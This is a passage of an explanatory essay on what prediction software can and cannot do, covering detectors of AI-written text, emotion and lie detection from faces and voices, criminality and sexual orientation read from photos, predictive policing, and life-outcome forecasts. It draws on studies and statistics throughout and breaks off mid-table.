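Tests from 2026 cover newer models. Epoch AI, a research group, took 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 authors had published before ChatGPT existed. It compared them with passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from short, simple prompts. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages, 16 of them fiction, while Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. (All three detectors miss more when somebody tries to evade them, between 10% and 18% of AI passages in this test.)

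*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. One of the researchers works for Pangram. They also tested general-purpose models such as Gemini 4 Carbon, which did about as well as Pangram when given only a written instruction and the document. These models can also quote the passages that led to a verdict, which gives an accused writer something to dispute, though a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

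Nakajima and Mizuno's results were more mixed. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT, and sent 400 rewrites from each version to Pangram.

| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
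| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 3% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |

Even zero errors in 9,687 texts can't confirm the lowest advertised error rates. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or 1 in 25,000. The test result is consistent with that rate, but also with rates several times higher, up to about 0.03%.

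Pangram did worst on Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23, missing 79.8% of its rewrites. To study how detectors perform as new models appear, Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4%. The rewrites therefore did contain information that distinguishes them from human writing, but the other detectors had not learned to use it.

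This argument uses the inequality behind the AUC bound in reverse, to infer a minimum TV from a detector's results. If a detector catches 97.4% of AI texts and flags 1% of human ones, TV is at least about 0.96 for texts of that kind. For Desai and colleagues' collections, TV must be about 0.97. The 2023 worry that better models would make TV small has not come true for ordinary text from the models tested.

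New models are still a problem in practice, because a detector may have to classify their text before anyone has retrained it on them. Running many specialized detectors together doesn't easily solve this, because each one adds false alarms of its own. When Nakajima and Mizuno combined all 23 of theirs, the combination caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12% of the human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

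### Non-native writers

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for a small group. If non-native speakers write one essay in 20, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of their essays and nobody else's, its overall false positive rate is 0.5%.

Goldbach (2026) argues in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that detectors are unreliable, citing a test in which seven of them wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Goldbach took the figure from a blog post from summer 2026, but the test was done in 2023, so it is weak evidence about the detectors on sale now. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, responded to the 2023 findings by reporting that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words.

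Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing company between 2018 and 2022. (One of the researchers works there.) The detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so these detectors were partly responding to style. A low false positive rate doesn't make a detector good. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, but in Nakajima and Mizuno's test it missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites.

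Detectors can do even worse in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged 81.4% of human passages. Its AUC was 0.29, so reversing its scores would have improved it. The near-zero rates that Desai and colleagues report are for English only. A university with many foreign students would need to test a detector on their essays, at the length they usually submit.

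### Text that AI has edited

Many writers draft a text themselves and ask a chatbot to improve it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, imitated this by having Gemini 3 Flash refine published abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After refinement, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

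These flags are correct if the detector is supposed to find any text whose wording AI changed, but they are false accusations if the rules allow polishing and forbid only AI drafts. The AI was told to improve the prose, which goes beyond correcting grammar. The two detectors also flagged 15% and 9% of the unaltered recent abstracts, but nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI.

Even researchers define AI-written text differently. In some of the collections that Desai and colleagues used, a text counts as AI prose after an edit that changes about 2% of its words, whereas Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. Buyers also have to decide how to treat intermediate labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT, but much higher rates if "mixed" counted as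 AI use.

A rule that allows polishing but not ghostwriting needs a detector that can tell who had the ideas. A March 2026 paper was titled *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. The word "currently" was sensible, because by November a model could usually tell who had the ideas. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 credited a person with the ideas in 99% of the texts where a person had the ideas and AI wrote or edited the prose, and wrongly did so in 11% of the texts that were entirely AI-generated. Some of the edited texts were still almost entirely in the person's own words, so a text that a model wrote from a student's rough outline would probably be harder to judge.

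### What a seller can claim

The bound means that no detector can always be right, because people and models sometimes write the same thing. It also rules out high accuracy on single sentences and other short texts for which TV is low.

The bound can't settle a claim such as "catches 97% of AI-written English essays of over 500 words and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 human ones", because nobody can calculate the total variation distance (TV) between real human and AI-written essays. The seller has to test the detector on the writers and models that customers will encounter, and repeat the test when new models come out.

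A bad result in such a test only puts a lower bound on the TV. If Workado's detector caught 53% of AI texts and flagged 4% of human ones, the TV was at least 0.49 for that kind of text. It could have been 0.5, in which case nobody could have built a much better detector, or it could have been 0.99. General-purpose models once looked just as unpromising. In Desai and colleagues' sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose only 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time with the same instructions.

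## Can emotions, lies or character be read from a face or voice?

Software that claims to read emotions, honesty or character from a face or voice often has no right answer to find, and researchers often have no known cases to test it on. A detector of AI-written text usually does have a right answer, and researchers can test it on texts whose authors they know. There is still plenty of demand for software that claims to read people. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work, according to *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (The Irish Times, 2026). In September 2026 the Pentagon was seeking $30.3 million for an AI lie detector to vet its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*).

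Such software can fail for three reasons, and each takes different evidence to establish. The trait may not exist. It may exist but not show in a face or voice. Or it may show so faintly that software beats chance across thousands of people but can't judge any one of them.

### Checking a measure of something invisible

Psychologists can't measure conscientiousness directly, so they check indirectly whether a test measures it (construct validity). Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants for conscientiousness from a video interview. The scores should agree with other measures of conscientiousness, such as questionnaires or former colleagues' opinions (convergent validity). They should not track something else more closely, such as attractiveness, accent or webcam quality (discriminant validity). And they should predict what conscientious people do, such as meeting deadlines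 (predictive validity). The scores must also be stable, so auditors of hiring tools test whether the same applicant gets the same result twice.

A product can pass one of these checks and still measure the wrong thing. If it was trained on strangers' first impressions, its scores will agree well with other strangers' first impressions, whether or not those impressions are correct.

The result can also depend on the formula. *Robust to Which Measure?* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) describes a test of whether more complex stories are also more emotional, using 351,734 written accounts of relationships. The correlation was −0.06 when the researcher subtracted negative feeling from positive feeling, so that love and anger in the same story canceled out. It was 0.22 with a formula that counted both, though a seller could call either formula's score "emotional intensity".

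### From a scowl to anger

Microsoft once offered a service that it said could detect eight states, including anger, contempt and a neutral mood, from video of a face. It told customers that emotions are "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the evidence supports this belief. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*.

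For software that labels scowling people "angry", what counts is the PPV, here the share of scowling people who are angry. According to Barrett and colleagues, the step from face to emotion is sound only if four conditions hold:

- People usually scowl when they are angry (reliability).
- They rarely scowl when they are not angry (specificity).
- Both of these are true across situations and cultures (generalizability).
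- The people whom researchers counted as angry really were angry (validity).

The evidence that people reliably show an emotion with the expected face is weak. One analysis pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% for individual emotions. Angry people scowl more often than they would by chance, but most of the time they do something else.

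Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion. People scowl when they are angry, for example, but also when they are confused or concentrating. Psychologists long took the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth, as a sign of real happiness. But in one study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight smiled this way, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time.

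A hypothetical example shows how these two weaknesses combine. A camera records an office worker at 1,000 moments, and the worker is angry at 100 of them. If the worker scowls at 20% of the angry moments and 5% of the others, the camera records 20 angry scowls and 45 scowls of concentration or confusion. Software that detects every scowl perfectly and labels each one as anger is right about 31% of the scowls and misses 80 of the 100 angry moments.

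The case for universal emotional expressions relies heavily on posed faces. When researchers asked students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States to show how they express various emotions, the poses for anger, fear and surprise were fairly similar. But poses show how people believe they express emotions, and these poses matched the textbook faces much better than spontaneous faces do. The strongest test of universality would be to measure spontaneous facial movements during emotions in a small, remote society, and Barrett and colleagues found no study that had done this.

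Even professional actors do not reliably make the textbook faces for most emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analyzed photographs of actors performing detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors made the textbook face with even moderate consistency only for fear, happiness and surprise.

### Whose emotion is it?

Validity is the hardest condition to meet, because no blood test or brain scan reliably identifies anger. Researchers have to ask the participants, use their own judgment or ask onlookers. Onlookers' labels are cheap to collect, so most large training datasets contain only those. Even if ten onlookers agree that a face looks angry, all ten may be wrong about what the person feels.

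The way researchers ask the question can also inflate agreement about which emotion a face shows. In many experiments, participants had to match a face to one of a few emotion words. Barrett and colleagues report that this method produces agreement even for invented emotions with made-up expressions. When participants could choose their own words, they agreed much less.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that researchers have confused how people respond to the look of a face with how accurately they read the feeling behind it. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) makes a similar point about voices, that the emotion an actor was told to perform, the emotion listeners hear and the emotion the speaker reports are different things to measure. Consistent labels don't show which of the three a product should predict.

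*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers trained models on onlookers' labels for 237 hours of podcasts, then tested them on 273 English monologues. The speakers had rated their own feelings right after speaking, on one scale from calm to excited and another from negative to positive. The researchers measured agreement using a coefficient that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for none.

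| | Calm to excited | Negative to positive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best podcast-trained model against onlookers | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Best podcast-trained model against the speakers | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Onlookers against the speakers | −0.04 | 0.30 |

The models imitated onlookers fairly well, but the onlookers themselves could not tell how excited the speakers felt. More labels of the same kind would therefore not have helped. (The comparison is a little unfair to the onlookers, who rated clips of about 12 seconds, while each speaker gave one rating for about two minutes.)

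Agreement was much higher in a second dataset of acted conversations, at 0.56 and 0.78 between performers and onlookers. But those performers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were also judging as onlookers.

A company could honestly sell software that predicts how listeners will describe a voice, which might help an actor or a call center trainer. If the company advertises that the software detects how a speaker *feels*, it is making a different claim.

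### The case for emotion recognition

Some psychologists think critics understate the link between faces and feelings. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined earlier studies and found an average co-occurrence effect of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between the strength of an emotion and the strength of its expression was 0.30. They concluded that emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, noting that the association is larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology. It also argued that the analysis had left out relevant studies.

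Both readings are defensible, because a correlation can be large for a psychological theory and still useless for a product. If two quantities follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, we can pick two people at random and ask whether the one with the stronger expression also has the stronger emotion. The answer is yes in a share of pairs equal to

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

For a correlation of 0.30 this is 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

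Averaging over many people can make a weak signal strong. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. Viewers' faces, taken together, predicted the average feelings a video produced very well, though individuals varied a lot and many Japanese expressions were subtler.

To see why averaging helps, suppose each viewer's smile depends on how funny a clip is and on the viewer's own habits and mood, and the personal part has ten times the variance. One viewer's smile then has a correlation of 0.30 with how funny the clip is. If the personal parts are independent, the average smile of 100 viewers has a correlation of 0.95. A film studio can therefore learn which jokes work from the same kind of data that tells an employer very little about one worker. (The EU bans emotion recognition at work and in schools,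 with some exceptions.)

Another common reply is that products can use more signals than the face. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people talked with a small robot. They often kept a serious "poker face" even when they felt good, and the face software labeled attentive people as disgusted in 62.5% of cases. A language model that analyzed what they said did considerably better. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because people often say how they feel.

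Similarly, El-Tawil and colleagues found that their language model's agreement with speakers on negative and positive feelings rose to 0.8 for the monologues with the most personal content, and was near zero for the least personal. The same model scored how personal each monologue was, so the result needs checking with human ratings. Still, it suggests that some emotions can be inferred when people talk about things that matter to them. This supports software that interprets what people say in context, but not cameras that score silent faces.

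### Does a lie show?

A researcher can know for certain that someone lied, but the person's face or voice may not show it. People who watch or listen to others correctly judge whether they are lying only about 54% of the time, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a test of language models as lie detectors.

The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed that hidden emotions leak out in micro-expressions, which last a fraction of a second. Catching liars this way requires that lying produces an emotion such as fear, that the fear shows on the face, that the observer recognizes it, and that honest people don't look afraid too. The last assumption is especially doubtful at an airport, where an honest passenger may fear flying, missing a connection or being disbelieved. A camera may be unable to distinguish that passenger from an equally frightened liar.

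The US government trained airport staff to look for 94 signs that someone might be a terrorist, including micro-expressions. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, it spent $900 million on the program between 2007 and 2013, and critics objected that the program was being used without scientific validation.

In 2018, as Sharma recounts, the EU began using an AI system at the border that was advertised as detecting lies from travelers' micro-expressions. The system, iBorderCtrl, was tried in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, with an animated border guard asking the questions. Its developers had reported an accuracy of about 76% in an early test on some 30 volunteers, about half of whom played liars. The test was very small, and pretending to lie in a laboratory carries none of the risks of lying to a border guard.

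Even if the 76% accuracy held at a real border, for both liars and honest travelers, the system would have the same problem as polygraphs that screen for spies. If 1 traveler in 1,000 lied, only about 0.3% of the travelers it flagged would be lying.

Language models have not done better so far. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends. On interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic.

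A high detection rate can be misleading. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that a model recognized 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, which means it called about 80% of truthful people liars. If 10% of people lie, about 11% of those the model accuses are liars, barely more than if it had picked people at random.

*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recordings of a party game in which players lie about their secret roles. The rules and a record of every move show which claims are false. The models were given video and audio of the players and could label each statement true, false or neutral. In games between novices, GPT-4o was right about 74% of all statements but only 28% of those that were true or false. It did well overall because most statements were neutral. A small open model scored highest on the true and false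 statements, at 68.5%, but did not correctly identify a single lie.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Critics of the Pentagon's plans argue that scanning speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific support and will compound errors (Sternstein, 2026, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*). Software could still expose some liars by comparing a traveler's story with hotel bookings and passport stamps, but it would be checking facts, and the traveler's face would add little.

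### Criminality: no such trait

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that software could tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used identity photos of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them labeled criminal, and their best classifier was right 89.51% of the time. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016), they defended the work as pure academic research and opposed any practical use.

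Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, argue that software can't identify criminals from their faces, because nobody can say what the right answers would be. They imagine photographs of one person at five moments: before ever thinking of a crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. If the software should label all five photographs "criminal", the person must have been born a criminal and look like one. If it should label only the later ones, then deciding on a crime, committing it or being convicted must change a person's face. The same face would also need different labels under different laws, since someone who uses marijuana in the United States can be a criminal under federal law but not under state law.

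The classifier may have reached almost 90% by picking up on differences between the sources of the photos. The criminals' photos came from police sources and the others from the internet. Any consistent difference between the two, such as the camera or the lighting, would be a confounder, letting the software score well without learning anything about criminals. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov noted that the non-criminals in the published examples wore white collars and seemed to smile slightly.

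Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped out the collars, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only somewhat more relaxed faces. They also gave the photos random labels and showed that their classifiers could no longer separate the photos by label. This is good evidence that the classifiers had not simply memorized the faces. But it doesn't rule out a confounder, because random labels also break the link between the label and the source of the photo.

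Bowyer and colleagues showed how strong such a confounder can be. They trained a simple classifier on 1,721 police mugshots, labeled criminal, and 1,721 ordinary photos from another collection, labeled non-criminal. The classifier was right on 95.86% of photos it had not seen. They then ran it on 689 photos from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. It classified 63% of these people as criminals.

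Wu and Zhang conceded that treating convictions as ground truth was "a serious oversight", and that they had not controlled for social class. They also calculated that, with a crime rate of 0.36%, a detection rate of 89% and a false positive rate of 7%, a man picked at random and flagged by their classifier has a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. This figure, which they offered to calm fears about the technology, is also a good reason never to use it.

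Bowyer and colleagues suggest that researchers who still want to look for criminality in faces compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record. A real correlation between faces and convictions would not show that criminality is a trait, because the courts might be causing the correlation by judging people on their looks. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that defendants who look untrustworthy receive harsher sentences.

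### Sexual orientation: a signal in the photograph

Sexual orientation is a real trait, so the argument about criminality doesn't apply to it. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, then at Stanford University, reported testing software on photos from a dating site. Given one photo each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which man was gay 81% of the time. For women the figure was 71%. With five photos of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

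These figures are AUCs, so Wang and Kosinski also gave an example of the software's results for 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photos of each. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, which is far better than chance, but the other 53 were straight.

They suggested that hormones before birth might shape both faces and sexual orientation. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell found a simpler explanation in a survey of 8,000 Americans. Gay and straight people differed on average in how often they wore makeup, glasses or beards, and in the angle of their selfies. Given one gay and one straight woman, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight was right 63% of the time, with a coin toss if both or neither wore it. Adding six more yes-or-no questions raised this to 70%, almost as accurate as the software was with one photo.

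The software may therefore have learned how people present themselves on a dating site, which varies with fashion and place. Sharma's claim that nobody can read sexual orientation from facial *features* could still be true, but the stronger claim that photographs contain no information about it is false. This matters in countries that punish homosexuality, where even software that is often wrong can expose some gay people and endanger many others.

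### Personality: too weak to judge one person

Personality can also be measured, and questionnaires for traits such as conscientiousness and extraversion have passed many tests of validity. In 2020 Alexander Kachur and colleagues trained software to predict people's questionnaire scores from their photos. The average correlation was about 0.24. The researchers reported that, given two people, the software correctly picked the one who scored higher on a trait 58% of the time.

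Five years later, the economist Marius Guenzel and colleagues applied the same approach to photos of about 96,000 graduates of American MBA programs. The software's personality scores helped to predict the graduates' pay, their later careers and the rank of their business school.

One of the usual checks of construct validity is whether a measure predicts what the trait should predict. The scores appear to pass this check, but they could do so without measuring personality. Employers see faces too, and if they prefer people who look confident or attractive, software that measures looks will predict pay. Graduates who spend money on a good portrait may also differ from those who don't. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to show that the scores still predict careers among people who look equally attractive and have equally professional photos, or where employers never saw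 a face.

Even if the scores do reflect personality, an employer could not use them to choose fairly between two applicants, because the more conscientious applicant gets the higher score in only 58% of pairs. And if the scores partly measure how earlier employers reacted to people's looks, a company that hires by them will repeat those reactions while claiming to measure character.

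## Can crimes and individual life outcomes be predicted?

Unlike a claim to see criminality in a face, a forecast of a burglary or an eviction has a right answer, because the event either happens or doesn't. Forecasting is difficult because the data are incomplete. Many crimes are never recorded, and much of what decides a person's future happens after the software makes its forecast.

### Crimes that nobody records

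Developers of crime forecasts need to know where and when past crimes took place to train their software and check it. But police records contain only crimes that somebody reported or officers found. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), an investigation by an American news organization, cites a 2019 government report that only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police.

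Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 assaults a year, and victims report 60 in the first and 30 in the second. Software trained on the reports will rate the first neighborhood as twice as dangerous. The forecasts will look correct if the developer checks them against the next year's reports. Counting the 110 unreported assaults would reveal the mistake, but nobody has a list of them.

Surveys can estimate how many crimes go unreported across a country, but not when and where each one happened. Correcting the records by a fixed percentage doesn't work either, because reporting rates differ between groups. Software that learns from what officers find on patrol can also send them back to the same places.

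This is why Raji and colleagues count many predictive policing tools as "arguably" practically impossible. The argument is much weaker for some crimes than for others. Police learn of most murders, and of most car thefts because insurers want a police report. Anyone can test a company's claim to forecast *reported* car thefts, but a company that claims to forecast where assaults will *occur* can't know whether it is right.

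### 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield

Geolitica (PredPol until 2021) sold software that used crime reports to forecast where crimes were likely each day. The Markup tested the forecasts the software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February 25 to December 18, 2018. The software made 80 forecasts a day. Each was for one type of crime in a box about 500 feet on each side, during a police shift of just over 11 hours.

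Deterrence makes such forecasts hard to test. If officers visit a box and no crime follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the officers may have scared off the criminal. The Markup could avoid this problem only because Plainfield's police hardly used the software. Officers had visited just 129 of the 23,760 boxes, and the department said those visits were coincidental. The Markup excluded those boxes from its analysis.

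It counted each of the other 23,631 forecasts as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type inside the box during the shift. It enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

| Type of crime | Forecasts | Correct forecasts | Reported crimes | Reported crimes that the software forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 |
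| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 |
| All forecast types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 |

The headline success rate of under 0.5% partly reflects how many forecasts the software issued. Plainfield had only about one reported crime of these types per day. Even if exactly one forecast had matched each of the 336 crimes, only about 1.4% of the forecasts would have been correct.

The share of crimes that the software forecast, 10%, is more informative if we compare it with what random boxes would achieve. At any moment, the enlarged boxes for robbery and assault covered about 2% of Plainfield, so random boxes would have contained about 3 of the 139 crimes. The software's boxes contained 20. For burglary, random boxes would have contained about 4 of the 116 crimes and the software's contained 8, a difference that could easily be luck. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better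 than "blindly throwing darts at a map". That seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

But police officers already know where crime is common, so a department without the software wouldn't have to guess at random. The Markup cites a Seattle study that found half of all reported incidents over 14 years took place on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. The Markup did not compare Geolitica with a simple map of past crimes, so its analysis doesn't show whether the software improved on such a map.

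Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year. The Markup's news story *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes a testimonial on Geolitica's website in which a Plainfield sergeant described a robbery 10 feet from a forecast location. With 80 forecasts a day, we should expect a few such hits, so they are weak evidence that the software works.

### The case for forecasting places

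Randomized trials offer some support for crime forecasting. In 2015, researchers including founders of PredPol published results from Los Angeles and from Kent, England. The boxes that forecasting software marked on a map captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as boxes chosen by police analysts. In Los Angeles, officers received either the software's boxes or the analysts', selected at random each day. Patrols in the software's boxes reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols in the analysts' boxes had no clear effect.

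Randomization deals with the problem of deterrence because it compares crime under the two methods, so nobody needs to know what would have happened in a particular box. But some of the researchers had a stake in the company, and the researchers too could count only recorded crime. A trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no clear reduction in property crime. The trials suggest that forecasts can sometimes help a police force, but they don't show that the benefit is reliable.

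They do count against the strongest version of the impossibility argument. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that calculations from social data give a true prediction only if the future is exactly like the past, because societies, unlike earthquakes, do not follow fixed laws. This would be right if a forecast had to be certain, but a forecast of probabilities only needs the pattern to last long enough to be useful. The concentration of crime in Seattle lasted 14 years.

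Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a patrol management product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's code for predicting crime. But it had bought another predictive policing company, HunchLab, in 2018.

Some cities use crime data to decide which places to improve instead of where to send patrols. Newark, New Jersey, used a method called risk terrain modeling, which compares crime records with land use, and found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organization then used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. This use doesn't require predicting when the next assault will happen, but the results still depend on which assaults people report.

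### Six outcomes at age 15

Agencies and companies also buy forecasts about individuals, such as whether a child will suffer abuse or a student will drop out. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how accurate such forecasts could be with very good data. They invited other researchers to compete.

Their competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had visited or questioned the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. The competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, including interviews with parents and teachers and the results of psychological tests. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

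- the child's grades;
- the child's grit, or perseverance;
- whether the household had been evicted;
- how much material hardship it suffered, such as going hungry or being unable to pay bills;
- whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job;
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

The competitors built their models using the outcomes of half the families. The organizers kept the other outcomes for scoring, so a model could not do well by memorizing the answers. 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

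Salganik and colleagues scored the submissions by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best submissions reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from predicting the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller.

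A simple four-variable model was only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself or something close to it at age 9.

The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were large for the families in which the event happened and small for the rest, as one would expect if the models gave nearly everyone a low probability. So the models mostly missed the families that an agency would want to find.

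*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what scores in such contests can prove, argues that these results do not show that life outcomes are *inherently* unpredictable. The results cover only six outcomes, one group of families and one set of questions. The study accepts the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalized people.

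A larger study that Salganik co-wrote makes it less likely that the predictions were poor because of which outcomes were chosen. In *Machine Learning Models ... Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes for the same families and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the median outcome, the selected model beat a single-variable model by only 0.01.

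A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including the child's height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53). But for height, a model that used only the child's sex and relative height at age 9 did about as well as the complex one. Cantrell and colleagues did not test some newer methods. They also forecast six years ahead, while social agencies often need forecasts only weeks or months ahead, which may be more accurate.

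### Why the errors remain

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study. They combined the interviews with a standard way of splitting a prediction error into two parts. Let X be everything recorded about a family, Y the outcome and *g*(X) the model's prediction. Let *m*(X) be the average outcome of all families that have the record X. Then, averaged over families,

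(Y − *g*(X))² = (Y − *m*(X))² + (*m*(X) − *g*(X))².

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which plays the same role here as the Bayes error does for yes-or-no questions. Two families can have identical records and still end up differently, and no method that uses only the records can tell them apart. In Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life*, Lundberg gives the example of a parent who dies during the child's teenage years, after the last interview.

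The second term is the learning error, which arises when a model has not found the best rule for using the records, for instance because it was trained on too few families. This error could be large with 12,942 variables and only about 2,100 families to learn from. Training on more families would reduce the learning error but not the first term.

"Irreducible" is a slightly misleading name, because the size of the error depends on what X contains. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) stresses that better measurement can reduce some of it. For example, if the interviewers had asked about a parent's illness, a later death might have been less surprising, but a car accident would still have been a surprise. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), the final version of the interview study, concludes that we should expect many life outcomes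 to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

### Would millions of people help?

In 2024 Germans Savcisens and colleagues presented life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. They trained it on government records covering the population of Denmark. Its main test was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from 2016, so newspapers called it a death calculator. It scored about 11% higher on this test than the other methods they tried, which included life tables and simpler neural networks. It also predicted answers to a personality questionnaire.

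That is a real improvement, but early death differs from grades or eviction because age, sex and illness are already strong predictors of who will die. The result doesn't show that the same method would predict social outcomes well.

Dutch researchers organized a contest that tested this more directly. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 987 people. Others used government registers, with about 4 million people to learn from. (Savcisens was among the contest paper's many authors.)

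| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---:|---:|
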